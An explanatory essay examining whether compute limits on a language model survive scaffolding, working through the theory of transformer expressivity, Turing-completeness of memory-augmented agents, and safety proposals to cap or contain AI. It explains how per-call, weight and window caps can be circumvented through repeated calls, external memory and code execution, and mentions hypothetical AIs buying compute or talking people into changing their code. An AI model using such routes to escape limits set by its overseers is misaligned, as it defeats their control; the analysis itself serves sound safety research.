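# Whether a compute limit on an AI model still holds when the model has external memory, code execution and other models to call

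## Identify what the limit restricts

A compute limit is a cap on the computation that an AI system may do. Developers set caps to control cost, regulators use them to decide which systems need oversight, and some safety researchers have proposed them to keep an AI from becoming more capable than the people in charge of it. The cap often applies to a model, the trained neural network in a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. But a deployed model usually works with ordinary software that stores files, runs programs and calls the same model again or other models, and the cap may not cover any of these operations.

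Suppose a company promises that its model will generate at most 10,000 tokens (roughly, short words) per call. Overnight, the company's software calls the model 1,000 times, carries notes from one call to the next in a file, and runs a program the model has written, which tries a billion combinations. The company has kept its promise, but it is much less clear how far the promise limited the total computation.

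### The model and the software around it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fixed rules for computing with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The model takes in text as a string of tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. One run of the model, called a forward pass, produces one next token. To produce longer text, software appends that token to the string and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end token or the loop reaches a preset limit. A call is one such loop, from prompt to reply. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process in one forward pass, and text outside it has no effect on the next token.

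The scaffold is the ordinary software that builds the prompts, stores data and decides when to call the model again. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. A tool is a program, such as a web search or a calculator, that the scaffold runs when the model's output requests it. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on securing these systems, describes an external executor that runs the tool and a scaffold that adds the model's reasoning, its action and the tool's result to the context window after each round. The window fills up as a result, so on a long job a part of the scaffold called the context manager has to choose which stored text the model sees at each step.

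The example model has 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, which are the parameters used to compute each token (some designs leave most of their weights idle for any given token). Each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 2×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them. The context window is 100,000 tokens. The limit is 10,000 generated tokens per call, or about 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP of generation.

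Even this simple cap leaves out the compute used to read the prompt. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, so a prompt of 90,000 tokens adds about 1.8×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, nine times the compute that the cap covers.

### Finite automata, Turing machines and universality

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of possible states and no other memory. Two states are enough to report whether a string of 0s and 1s of any length has an odd number of 1s, because the machine can switch state at every 1 and ignore the 0s. But no finite automaton can check whether the brackets balance in arbitrarily long formulas. If the machine has 1,000 states, at least two of the first 1,001 nesting depths must lead to the same state, and it can't distinguish those depths afterwards.

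With an unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along, the machine becomes a Turing machine, the standard definition of what any algorithm can do. It can now easily check whether a formula's brackets balance. It moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, moves back to the nearest opening bracket not yet crossed out, crosses that out too, and repeats. If it can pair off every bracket this way, the formula balances. The same few rules work for a formula of any length, because the tape holds everything that grows with the length.

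A universal Turing machine takes the rules of another machine as part of its input and produces whatever that machine would have produced. If it is given the rules of the odd-or-even checker and the string 1011, it returns "odd". If it is given the bracket rules, it checks brackets, with no change to its own construction. A system that can run any algorithm in this way, given enough time and memory, is computationally universal, or Turing-complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most general-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete.

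No physical computer has unlimited memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, acknowledge the standard objection that a real machine with M bits of memory is only a finite automaton with 2<sup>M</sup> states. But one million bits, about 125 kilobytes, already gives 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, so knowing that the number is finite helps little in practice. Calling a computer universal in practice means that it is designed so that its rules need no change when someone adds memory.

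### Limits on kind and limits on amount

Some limits restrict the *kind* of computation a system can do. For example, the system may have no memory that grows with the size of the problem, or it may have fixed depth, meaning that every forward pass goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Other limits restrict the *amount* of computation, measured in FLOP, tokens or seconds, without removing any part of the system.

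Adding memory and simple tools can remove a limit on the kinds of computation a model can perform, even when the model's weights stay the same. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that a fixed transformer (the network design behind current language models) working with finite-precision numbers is not Turing-complete, but that an agent built from such transformers, a memory and simple tools is. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls transformers themselves Turing-complete, citing a 2021 proof by Pérez and colleagues, but that proof concerns an idealized transformer whose numbers have unlimited precision.

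*Neural Paging* (2026), a paper on context managers, describes an agent as a language model, the contents of its context window, the contents of an external memory, a policy for moving text between them and a function for retrieving stored text. The window's contents belong to Σ<sup>≤K</sup>, the strings of at most K tokens, while the memory's contents belong to Σ\*, the strings of any finite length. A cap on K therefore limits how much text the window can hold but not how much the memory can store.

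Repeated calls can get around a limit on the amount of computation if the limit applies to each call separately. A thousand calls to the example model can generate ten million tokens, using about 2×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, with every call inside its cap. A limit on the whole system's total computation still holds even when the system is universal, since a universal machine with ten seconds to run cannot finish a year's work. Such a limit also restricts the kind of computation, because a machine that must stop after N steps can visit at most N cells of its tape, or N+1 counting the starting cell. A limit on kind does not restrict the amount in the same way, since a finite automaton with two states can switch between them forever.

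### What a limit can attach to

A limit in FLOP or tokens means little until someone specifies which FLOP or tokens count toward it. The table uses the example system where possible.

| The limit attaches to | Example | What it leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Total FLOP spent on setting the weights | All use of the finished model |
| Weights | At most 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters | The number of tokens and calls |
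| Single call | At most 10,000 generated tokens | The number of calls, and all tool use between them |
| Task | At most 10 million generated tokens for one job | Other tasks, and the running time of tools if the budget counts only tokens |
| Whole system | Total FLOP, memory and seconds for all models and programs | Machines that nobody has included in the count |

Legal compute thresholds mostly apply to the training run. They may be a reasonable way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, but they do not limit what anyone does with a model afterwards.

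A limit on the weights does little to limit total computation, because a small program can run for a very long time. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Turing machine with only five states that starts on a blank tape and runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. In the example system, a cap on active parameters limits the compute used for each token but not the number of tokens the operator can generate.

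Distinguishing a task from the whole system also takes some care. If one task saves partial results to a file and the next task continues from them, one piece of work has used two compute budgets.

### Why anyone wants such a limit

People usually limit a model's compute to reduce cost. They also do it for safety, an idea that predates today's language-model agents. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one version, which he called "stunting", as running an AI on inferior hardware or data so that it cannot do much harm.

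Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) put numbers on this idea in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) They observe that AI systems tend to pass quickly from human-level to superhuman performance, as happened in Go, and propose using the limits of the human brain as ceilings. The AI should do no more operations per second than a brain, for which they cite an upper estimate of 10<sup>17</sup>. Its working memory should hold only two or three pointers to stored items, to match the few things a person can keep in mind at once, and it should retrieve data more slowly than people do. They call more than 10 Gb of storage unsafe because an AI with that much could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia (the comparison suggests they mean gigabytes). They also argue that an AI held to human level would not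 be manipulative enough to talk people into changing its code.

Measured against these ceilings, the example model is either far too weak to worry about or far over the limit, depending on the resource. At 100 tokens a second, it performs 2×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, one five-thousandth of the brain estimate. Its active weights alone take up 100 gigabytes at one byte each, ten times the storage ceiling. Its context window holds 100,000 tokens, whereas the proposal allows a few pointers.

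Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge part of this problem. They conclude that a cap on operations is not enough by itself, because evolution did not optimize the brain's algorithms for computing and a better-designed AI could get more out of the same number of operations. They also concede that a general intelligence may be impossible to build under such heavy constraints.

For a system with a scaffold, the main weakness in Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) is an assumption, mentioned only briefly, that some other safeguard stops the AI from upgrading its own hardware or deciding to "just buy computing power online". The journal version, *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), keeps that assumption. A ceiling on one machine restrains the AI only if the AI cannot reach a second machine, and a scaffold exists largely to give a model access to other machines. The 2018 paper also lists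 Bostrom's category of collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any one of them, but its hardware caps address speed and not many slow machines working together.

A more basic objection is that speed and memory are the wrong things to worry about. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, contrast capping with the physicist David Deutsch's view that a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory, and that technology can equalize both. Deutsch's point supports augmenting humans, but it also gives a reason to doubt caps, since the same disk or processor that would help a person keep up would help a capped AI get around its cap.

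Alfonseca and colleagues argue from computability theory, and their argument concerns the kind of computation a machine can do rather than the amount. They ask whether a checking program could decide, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. For any Turing machine T and input I, one can write a program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so the checker would reveal, for every machine and input, whether the machine halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist. The paper extends the result to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, and it concludes that no algorithm can guarantee strict containment.

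Alfonseca and colleagues reject limiting a superintelligence to restricted programs, although doing so could avoid the proof if the proof depends on universality. They argue that restricted programs would be no use here because people would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which need general-purpose programs and the state of the world as input.

The bigger trouble is how little the theorem rules out. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that it covers *arbitrary* programs, whereas engineers need to check *particular* ones and do so every day. CSER adds that designers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. This seems right, and it means that a system's being universal does not show that nobody can verify anything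 about it. (Whether a system that writes and runs its own code still fits CSER's description is another matter.)

A system that gives up universality can still be hard to check. Melo and colleagues consider a network with a fixed number of layers and an input of L bits. It always halts, so a tester could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and inspect every output. For the example model, with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, L is about 1.7 million. The number of inputs is therefore far larger than 2<sup>80</sup>, which Melo and colleagues give as an example of a tractable number of steps.

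Melo and colleagues instead recommend a guarantee that the system halts. A single forward pass always finishes, but a call might not, because the end token might never come up. Developers therefore stop the loop after a fixed number of steps, as the 10,000-token cap does. If the capped model then runs as an agent inside an outer loop, the system is no longer guaranteed to halt, because the outer loop might never end. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a global execution counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They claim that this makes the system's properties decidable in principle, not that it makes the system safe.

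The counter also has to count the right thing. If it advances only once per model call, a program that starts between two calls and never finishes will run indefinitely without the counter reaching its limit.

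## Work out what the model can compute alone

Without its scaffold, the example system is a network with fixed weights, a window of 100,000 tokens and a loop that appends one token at a time. What it can compute depends on how many forward passes it makes, how precisely it stores numbers and whether its window can grow. Published results on transformers often seem to contradict each other, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about these three factors.

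### The window as a finite memory

Suppose the software always picks the token that the model scores highest. The next token then depends only on the text in the window. When the window is full, each new token replaces the oldest one, so the next contents of the window also depend only on the present contents. The window has only finitely many possible contents, so the model is a finite automaton with one state for each.

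With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full window can hold (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>100,000</sup> = 10<sup>500,000</sup> different texts. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026), a paper on adding new tokens to a trained model, also counts partly filled windows by adding a blank symbol to the vocabulary, which multiplies the total by about 2.7. If the software picks tokens at random according to their scores, each state has several possible successors with fixed probabilities. The system is then a Markov chain with the same number of states. It is also finite-state as defined in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), because it has finitely many different probability distributions for the next symbol.

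If the deterministic version never stops, it must eventually return to a text it has already had in its window, and from then on it repeats itself forever. At 100 tokens a second, though, the model could run for more than 10<sup>499,990</sup> years before it ran out of new states. Most of those states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* suggests a more realistic count, in which only a small number b of tokens can sensibly follow any given text. Even with b = 10, about 10<sup>100,004</sup> texts remain.

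The model's 10<sup>500,000</sup> possible states are equivalent to about 1.66 million bits of memory, or 208 kilobytes, roughly three times the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. This small memory restricts the model more than being a finite automaton does, since every physical computer is also a finite automaton. For example, the model can't sort a list of ten million numbers by itself, because neither the list nor the half-sorted result fits in its context window.

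The count is also only an upper bound on what the model can do. The weights determine which state follows which, so the model is one particular automaton with that many states, and it may use them poorly.

### The fixed depth of one forward pass

A much tighter bound applies when the model has to answer in a single forward pass. The bound comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for each input length n.

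Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey, define the class TC<sup>0</sup> as the problems that such a family can solve under the following conditions:

- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Apart from NOT, a gate can take any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows at most polynomially with n, for example as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>.
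- The depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same for every n.

A transformer fits this description because its number of layers is fixed. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Averaging n numbers requires MAJORITY gates but only constant depth. Stacking one such circuit per layer gives a circuit whose depth still doesn't depend on n.

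This result assumes that the transformer computes with about log n bits per number. If the number of bits stays constant while the input grows, the bound drops to AC<sup>0</sup>, which is TC<sup>0</sup> without MAJORITY gates. AC<sup>0</sup> circuits provably cannot decide whether most of a string's bits are 1s. For a window of 100,000 tokens, log<sub>2</sub> n is about 17, close to the 16 bits that many deployed models use, so the assumption behind the TC<sup>0</sup> bound describes a real model reasonably well at that length.

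Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give three examples of tasks that are believed, but not proven, to lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>: directed graph connectivity (given a list of one-way streets, deciding whether someone can drive from A to B), solving systems of linear equations, and simulating arbitrary finite automata. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC<sup>0</sup> equals P, the class of all problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

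A model that is itself a finite automaton can still fail to simulate other finite automata. An automaton reads n symbols in n steps, each depending on the one before. A single forward pass receives all n symbols at once and must compute the result within a fixed number of layers.

TC<sup>0</sup> describes what happens as n grows without limit, but a deployed model has a maximum input length. If that maximum is 100,000 tokens, some enormous fixed circuit can solve any given yes-or-no problem on every allowed input, because it can store all the answers. The bound therefore doesn't prove that a particular model will fail on a particular map of streets. It does explain why difficulty should rise with the number of dependent steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, performed worse as that number grew.

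### Chain of thought

A model can compute more steps in sequence by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces and reads back before it answers. Each token requires another forward pass, which can build on the results of earlier ones. If the example model has 100 layers, a single pass is 100 layers deep, but a 10,000-token reply allows a sequence of up to a million layers. Only one token, or about 17 bits, links the end of one pass to the start of the next.

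Merrill and Sabharwal measure the gain by letting the number of intermediate tokens, t, depend on the input length n. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. Then:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

A suitable transformer can do anything in about t tokens that a Turing machine can do in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine with about t + log n cells of tape can do anything a transformer can do in t tokens, where n is the length of the input. A Turing machine can also do the transformer's work in roughly t<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup> steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

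| Intermediate tokens | For n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | At most TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | About 10 | At most what a Turing machine can do with log n cells of working tape |
| About n | About 1,000 | Every regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize), and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 if t = n<sup>2</sup> | Exactly P |

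Context-sensitive languages are a larger class, which machines can recognize with memory proportional to the input. When the number of extra tokens is logarithmic in the input length, Kolaitis and Sengupta give a stricter bound than Merrill and Sabharwal: transformers with the usual form of attention stay inside TC<sup>0</sup>. Under either bound, so few extra tokens add very little computational power. With one token per input symbol, the model can simulate any finite automaton by writing down its state after each symbol. With polynomially many, it can solve every problem in P, including the street-map problem.

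The proof that a transformer can follow a Turing machine uses the written text as a log. At each step the model writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it has just written on the tape and the direction in which it moves. Nobody stores the tape itself, so the model has to reconstruct the symbol under the machine's head:

1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's position.
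2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, so it now reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step. If the head has never visited a cell, the model takes that cell's symbol from the original input.

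Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume several idealizations. Attention must divide its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, a position may not attend to itself, and the network must be able to normalize selected parts of its internal vectors separately. Precision must grow as log(n + t), and every token must be able to attend to all earlier tokens. Their upper bounds require the limit on precision but not the special design choices. They warn that polynomially many passes through a large transformer would probably be impractical.

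A cap on generated tokens is therefore a real restriction on the model alone. If the prompt has 90,000 tokens, the 10,000-token cap allows one intermediate token for every nine tokens of input, too few to write down an automaton's state after each symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for directed connectivity takes about n<sup>2</sup> tokens, so, ignoring constant factors, it would exhaust the cap on inputs of about 100 tokens. (A cleverer method might need fewer.)

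A token cap works only if the model does its sequential work in tokens. Looped transformers instead send their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly, without writing any tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can carry out every deterministic computation that chain of thought allows, in the same number of iterations. A token cap would not count those iterations, but a cap in FLOP would.

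### Why papers disagree about Turing-completeness

Before their 2021 proof, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló showed in a conference paper, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. The transformer has only four layers, and its internal vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| is the number of the machine's states and |Σ| the number of its tape symbols. For the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, the vectors have about 30 entries.

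To follow that machine to the end, the transformer must produce one output per step and be able to look back over all 47 million outputs. It must also store positions precisely enough to tell them apart, which takes about 26 bits here and would take more for a longer run. The proof therefore needs unlimited precision, and Pérez and colleagues concede that their transformer is not Turing-complete if precision is fixed.

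The reasoning is easiest to see in a transformer with no information about word order. Its output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input, so it gives the same output for "ab" and "aabb" and can't determine whether the number of a's is even. Position labels solve this problem if the number of distinct labels is unlimited. Fixed precision allows only finitely many, so adding them amounts to using a larger alphabet.

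Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the literature mixes up two settings. In the *fixed-system* setting, the system keeps the same transformer, window length, numerical precision, rule for picking tokens and context manager for inputs of every length. In the *scaling-family* setting, longer inputs get a transformer with a longer window or more precise numbers. They point out that Turing-completeness requires a single system for each computable function, and that deployed models are fixed systems.

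Cui and colleagues compare a scaling family to a family of circuits. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in time T(n), then for each input length n there is a circuit of size about T(n)<sup>2</sup> that solves it. This result helps estimate how large a circuit has to be, but it doesn't make any one circuit universal. They interpret most claims of Turing-completeness in the same way, as estimates of the resources a transformer needs.

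*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) is the hardest case for this distinction. It uses a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and keeps both the precision and the number of parameters constant. The construction follows a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. A full context window behaves similarly, since the oldest token leaves as a new one arrives. By cycling through the queue, the machine can reach any part of a Turing machine's tape.

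Li and Wang conclude that a model with a window of s(n) tokens has the same power as a Turing machine with s(n) cells of tape, up to constant factors, provided the window can hold the input. For longer inputs, they change only the formula that marks the distance between tokens.

Cui and colleagues classify this as a scaling family of transformers, not a single transformer, because the window grows. Li and Wang could reply that it is still one transformer, since enlarging the window is like adding memory to an ordinary computer. That seems a fair description of the construction, but it doesn't help a deployed model whose developer has fixed its window at 100,000 tokens. The table gives the resources that Cui and colleagues attribute to each proof, for an input of n tokens and t generated tokens.

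| Proof | Window | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pérez and colleagues | n + t | Unlimited |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | n + t | About log(n + t) bits |
| Li and Wang | s(n), the tape space the problem needs | Constant |

Li and Wang's result means that a cap on the context window limits working memory but not running time. Forty binary cells can count through about a trillion values, so a model with a small window could in principle run for a very long time without repeating itself.

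Other papers state similar limits on their results. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) restates earlier proofs as constructions that simulate a machine only on inputs where it stays within a given time and space. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but acknowledges that practical models have bounded windows and calls this a limitation of such studies. The paper also notes that the existence of suitable weights doesn't imply that training will find them, a caveat that applies to every positive result above.

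What a fixed system can compute depends on its context manager. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer can recognize only regular languages if its manager just summarizes older text, but can be Turing-complete with read-write memory.

### A single transformer on unlimited input

Under differing assumptions, several theorems in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* show that a fixed transformer would not be universal even if its window were unlimited.

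With fixed precision, the transformer fails on ordinary arithmetic, because it cannot correctly answer every sum of the form 1+1+...+1. The proof assumes that every calculation keeps q decimal places, that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and that the model uses rotary position encoding, a common method that represents the distance between tokens by angles. Because of the rounding, the angles repeat with some period C. Once the sum is long enough, adding another C copies of "+1" changes nothing inside the network. Either the extra tokens receive attention weights that round to zero, or so many tokens share the same positive value that their total exceeds the largest permitted number, and the rule for overflow sets every weight to zero. The model then writes the same chain of thought and the same answer for both sums, although the correct answers differ by C.

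This objection to universality is sound, but it is a weak guide to when models fail in practice. The argument requires more than 10<sup>2q</sup> matching positions. At three decimal places, that is over a million, ten times the example model's window. Real chips also use floating-point numbers, which round and overflow differently from the numbers in the proof.

Unlimited precision leaves another difficulty, which is that a single token matters less and less as the text grows. Take an input of n tokens and a transformer with L layers, and change one token other than the last. The model's output scores then change by at most

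C<sub>F</sub> (ln n)<sup>L−1</sup> / n,

where the constant C<sub>F</sub> depends on the transformer but not on the input. The reason is that attention scores in a fixed transformer stay within fixed bounds, so no token among n can receive more than a constant multiple of 1/n of the attention. Each layer after the first adds at most one factor of ln n, because the change also reaches the last position through the tokens in between. The paper shows that the bound is tight, in that for every L some transformer comes within a constant factor of it on arbitrarily long inputs.

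For two layers, the expression without its constant falls from about 0.007 at 1,000 tokens to 0.0001 at 100,000. For deeper models, it rises until ln n = L − 1, then falls. With 32 layers, the turning point is at about 3×10<sup>13</sup> tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the bound is so large that it restricts nothing. The theorem therefore describes a limit that a model of ordinary depth would approach only on inputs far longer than any current context window.

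This bound proves incompleteness only under further assumptions. One theorem assumes that the model scores each correct token above every other token by at least some fixed margin. In arithmetic, changing a single digit can change the answer, but in a long enough expression the change moves the scores by less than the margin, so the model can't meet the margin for both answers. The argument doesn't apply to a model that simply picks the highest-scoring token, however small its lead.

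Under another theorem, which omits the margin, a trained transformer has probability zero of solving such a problem on all inputs. The theorem assumes that training produces a continuous distribution of possible weights, with no probability concentrated on exact values. This suits the idealized transformer but not a real one, whose stored weights can take only finitely many values. The theorem also assumes that each input has only a few acceptable chains of thought (for arithmetic, fewer than about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors). This is restrictive, since people can usually word the same calculation in many ways.

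None of this contradicts Pérez and colleagues, whose transformer uses hard attention. Hard attention can put all its weight on one position however long the text is, so a single token's influence need not fade. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* leaves open whether a transformer with ordinary attention and unlimited precision can be Turing-complete without these extra assumptions.

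## Check what memory the model can write to

On its own, the example model has at most the 208 kilobytes of memory in its context window. Most deployed systems also let the model save text elsewhere, such as in a notes file, a database or the code it is editing, and read it again later. This doesn't change the weights, the context window or the number of tokens per call, so caps on those still hold, but it can make the whole system computationally universal.

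### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed this for an existing model. He built a simple computer with the language model as its processor and a dictionary as its memory. The dictionary stores a value under each name, and ordinary software can look up or change any value. Some names are cell numbers, such as 41 or 42, and their values make up a tape. The name `i` holds the position of the head on that tape. The name `op` holds the model's next prompt, so it serves as the instruction register.

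The computer repeats this cycle:

1. The software fetches the prompt stored under `op`. If it finds the word "halt" there instead, the run ends.
2. The software replaces certain markers in the prompt with values from the dictionary.
3. The model reads the finished prompt and writes a reply.
4. The software searches the reply for assignments such as `x="1"` and updates such as `i+=1`, and changes the dictionary to match.

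The reply usually includes an assignment to `op`, which selects the next prompt. Each cycle is a new call, so the model keeps nothing from the previous one.

If the software could run arbitrary programs, the system would be universal whatever the model did. Schuurmans therefore let the software process prompts and replies only with operations that a finite automaton can perform, such as matching simple text patterns. Adding 1 to a number of any length is also allowed, because an automaton can work through the digits one at a time.

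For the program, Schuurmans chose one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, labelled A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1, with 0 serving as the blank. It starts in state A and halts when it reads a 1 in state J. Each state becomes one prompt. In plain English, the prompt for state A is:

- Set the result to "write 0, move right, go to B".
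- If the symbol under the head is 1, change the result to "write 1, move right, go to A".
- Give the result.

The software puts the same block of worked examples before every such prompt to show how assignments and conditions behave. In the actual notation, "Write 0, move right, go to B" is `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`. The model only has to copy `%[i]`, which the software then replaces with the position of the head. The model never receives that position and receives only one tape symbol per cycle.

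### Four cycles on a blank tape

Suppose every cell contains 0 and the head starts at cell 0. The first four cycles go as follows.

| Cycle | State | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next cell | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| 3 | C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | G |
| 4 | G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | G |

At the start of cycle 2, `op` holds the prompt for state B and `i` is 1. The software looks up cell 1, finds a 0 and inserts it into the prompt, so the condition becomes "if 0 equals 1". The condition is false, so the model should reply with the default result for state B, which is to write 1, move right and go to C. The software then stores a 1 in cell 1, raises `i` to 2 and copies the prompt for state C into `op`.

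In cycle 4, the head is back at cell 1 and reads the 1 written in cycle 2. Nothing else in the prompt for cycle 4 comes from cycle 2. The model's earlier output can affect its later behaviour only because the dictionary kept that symbol.

This universal machine does nothing useful with a blank tape. To make it run a particular algorithm, someone first has to write the algorithm and its input on the tape, in the code the machine uses.

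### Checking 29 prompts

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations. State F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so its prompt contains no condition, and the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans sent all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with the software always picking the highest-scoring token. All 29 replies were correct.

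These 29 checks cover runs of any length. If the dictionary matches the Turing machine's tape, state and head position before a cycle, and the reply is correct, it still matches them after the cycle. By induction, it matches them throughout the run.

Schuurmans reports that getting 29 correct replies required very compact prompts, and that the method failed with some of the models he tried. Conditions caused the most trouble because the model handled "if … then" but was unreliable with "if … then … else". Every prompt therefore sets a default result first and changes it if necessary. A smaller universal machine, with six states and four symbols, would have needed three conditions per state, and Schuurmans could make that work only by adding states.

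The induction also requires the model to give the same reply every time it gets the same prompt. If it made one mistake per million cycles on average, a run of a million cycles would have about a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake.

None of the caps on the example model would prevent this computation. Each reply is a few dozen tokens at most, far below the limit of 10,000. If the full prompt is about 1,000 tokens, it takes up one hundredth of the window. Only the number of calls and tape cells grows during the run.

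A cap on the system's total computation would stop this method quickly, because the method is extremely inefficient. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, the example model would spend about 2×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP on each step of the Turing machine, while an ordinary processor could carry out the same step in a handful of operations. A total budget of 2×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, enough to generate ten million tokens, would allow only about 10,000 steps.

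### An agent built to be universal

Cui and colleagues describe Schuurmans's result as experimental evidence because it doesn't explain how a transformer's weights produce the right replies. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* provides that explanation by constructing suitable transformers.

The agent in this proof has two transformers, a few simple tools and a memory that holds a string of text. In each cycle, the first transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop. If not, a tool passes text from the memory to the second transformer, which works out the next step, and another tool writes the result back to the memory. A single transformer can do both jobs if the prompt indicates which one is needed.

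For any Turing machine with |Q| states and |Σ| tape symbols, the paper constructs an agent that gives the same output on every input for which the machine halts. If the machine halts after T steps, the agent needs the resources listed below. Constant factors are omitted except in the number of cycles.

| Resource | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Layers in each transformer | Constant |
| Width of each transformer | \|Q\| × \|Σ\| |
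| Numerical precision | ln \|Q\| |
| Tokens per reply | ln \|Q\| |
| Cycles | At most T + 1 |
| Stored text | T + length of the input + log \|Q\| |

For a given universal machine, |Q| and |Σ| are fixed, so the first four rows are constants. A single agent with fixed weights, fixed precision and very short replies can therefore run any algorithm.

The theorem allows tools to compute any function that takes time proportional to the length of the text. This condition is loose enough that a tool could carry out a step of a universal Turing machine by itself. But the construction uses the same tools for every target machine, and the transformers supply that machine's rules.

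The paper also compares single models with agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The single model had to answer in one reply but could write out its reasoning. The agent kept the expression in memory, used one call to choose the next operation and another to calculate it, and then replaced that part of the expression with the result. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent was more accurate than the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

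On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because every extra call is another chance for error. For GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors across the whole test fell from 341 to 126, while replies that were cut off or badly formatted rose from 11 to 90. The agent made many more calls than the single model, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of extra computation.

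### A queue instead of a dictionary

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledge that the software in the 2023 system did part of the work. They replaced the dictionary with one long string and reduced the software's job to three operations:

1. Give the model the first few symbols of the string.
2. Add the model's reply to the end of the string.
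3. Delete the first symbol.

In ordinary text generation, each new token goes directly after the text the model has just read, but here it goes at the end of the string, which may be millions of symbols past that text.

This arrangement is equivalent to a Lag system, a model of computation that Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system consists of rules of the form

x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>…x<sub>N</sub> → y.

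If the string begins with x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>…x<sub>N</sub>, the system adds y to the end and deletes x<sub>1</sub>. When y is always a copy of x<sub>1</sub>, the string rotates, so "abc" becomes "bca", then "cab", then "abc" again. The string therefore works as a circular queue, and the model eventually reads every part of it. Li and Wang's construction also uses a queue but keeps it inside the context window, while the queue here can be much longer than the window.

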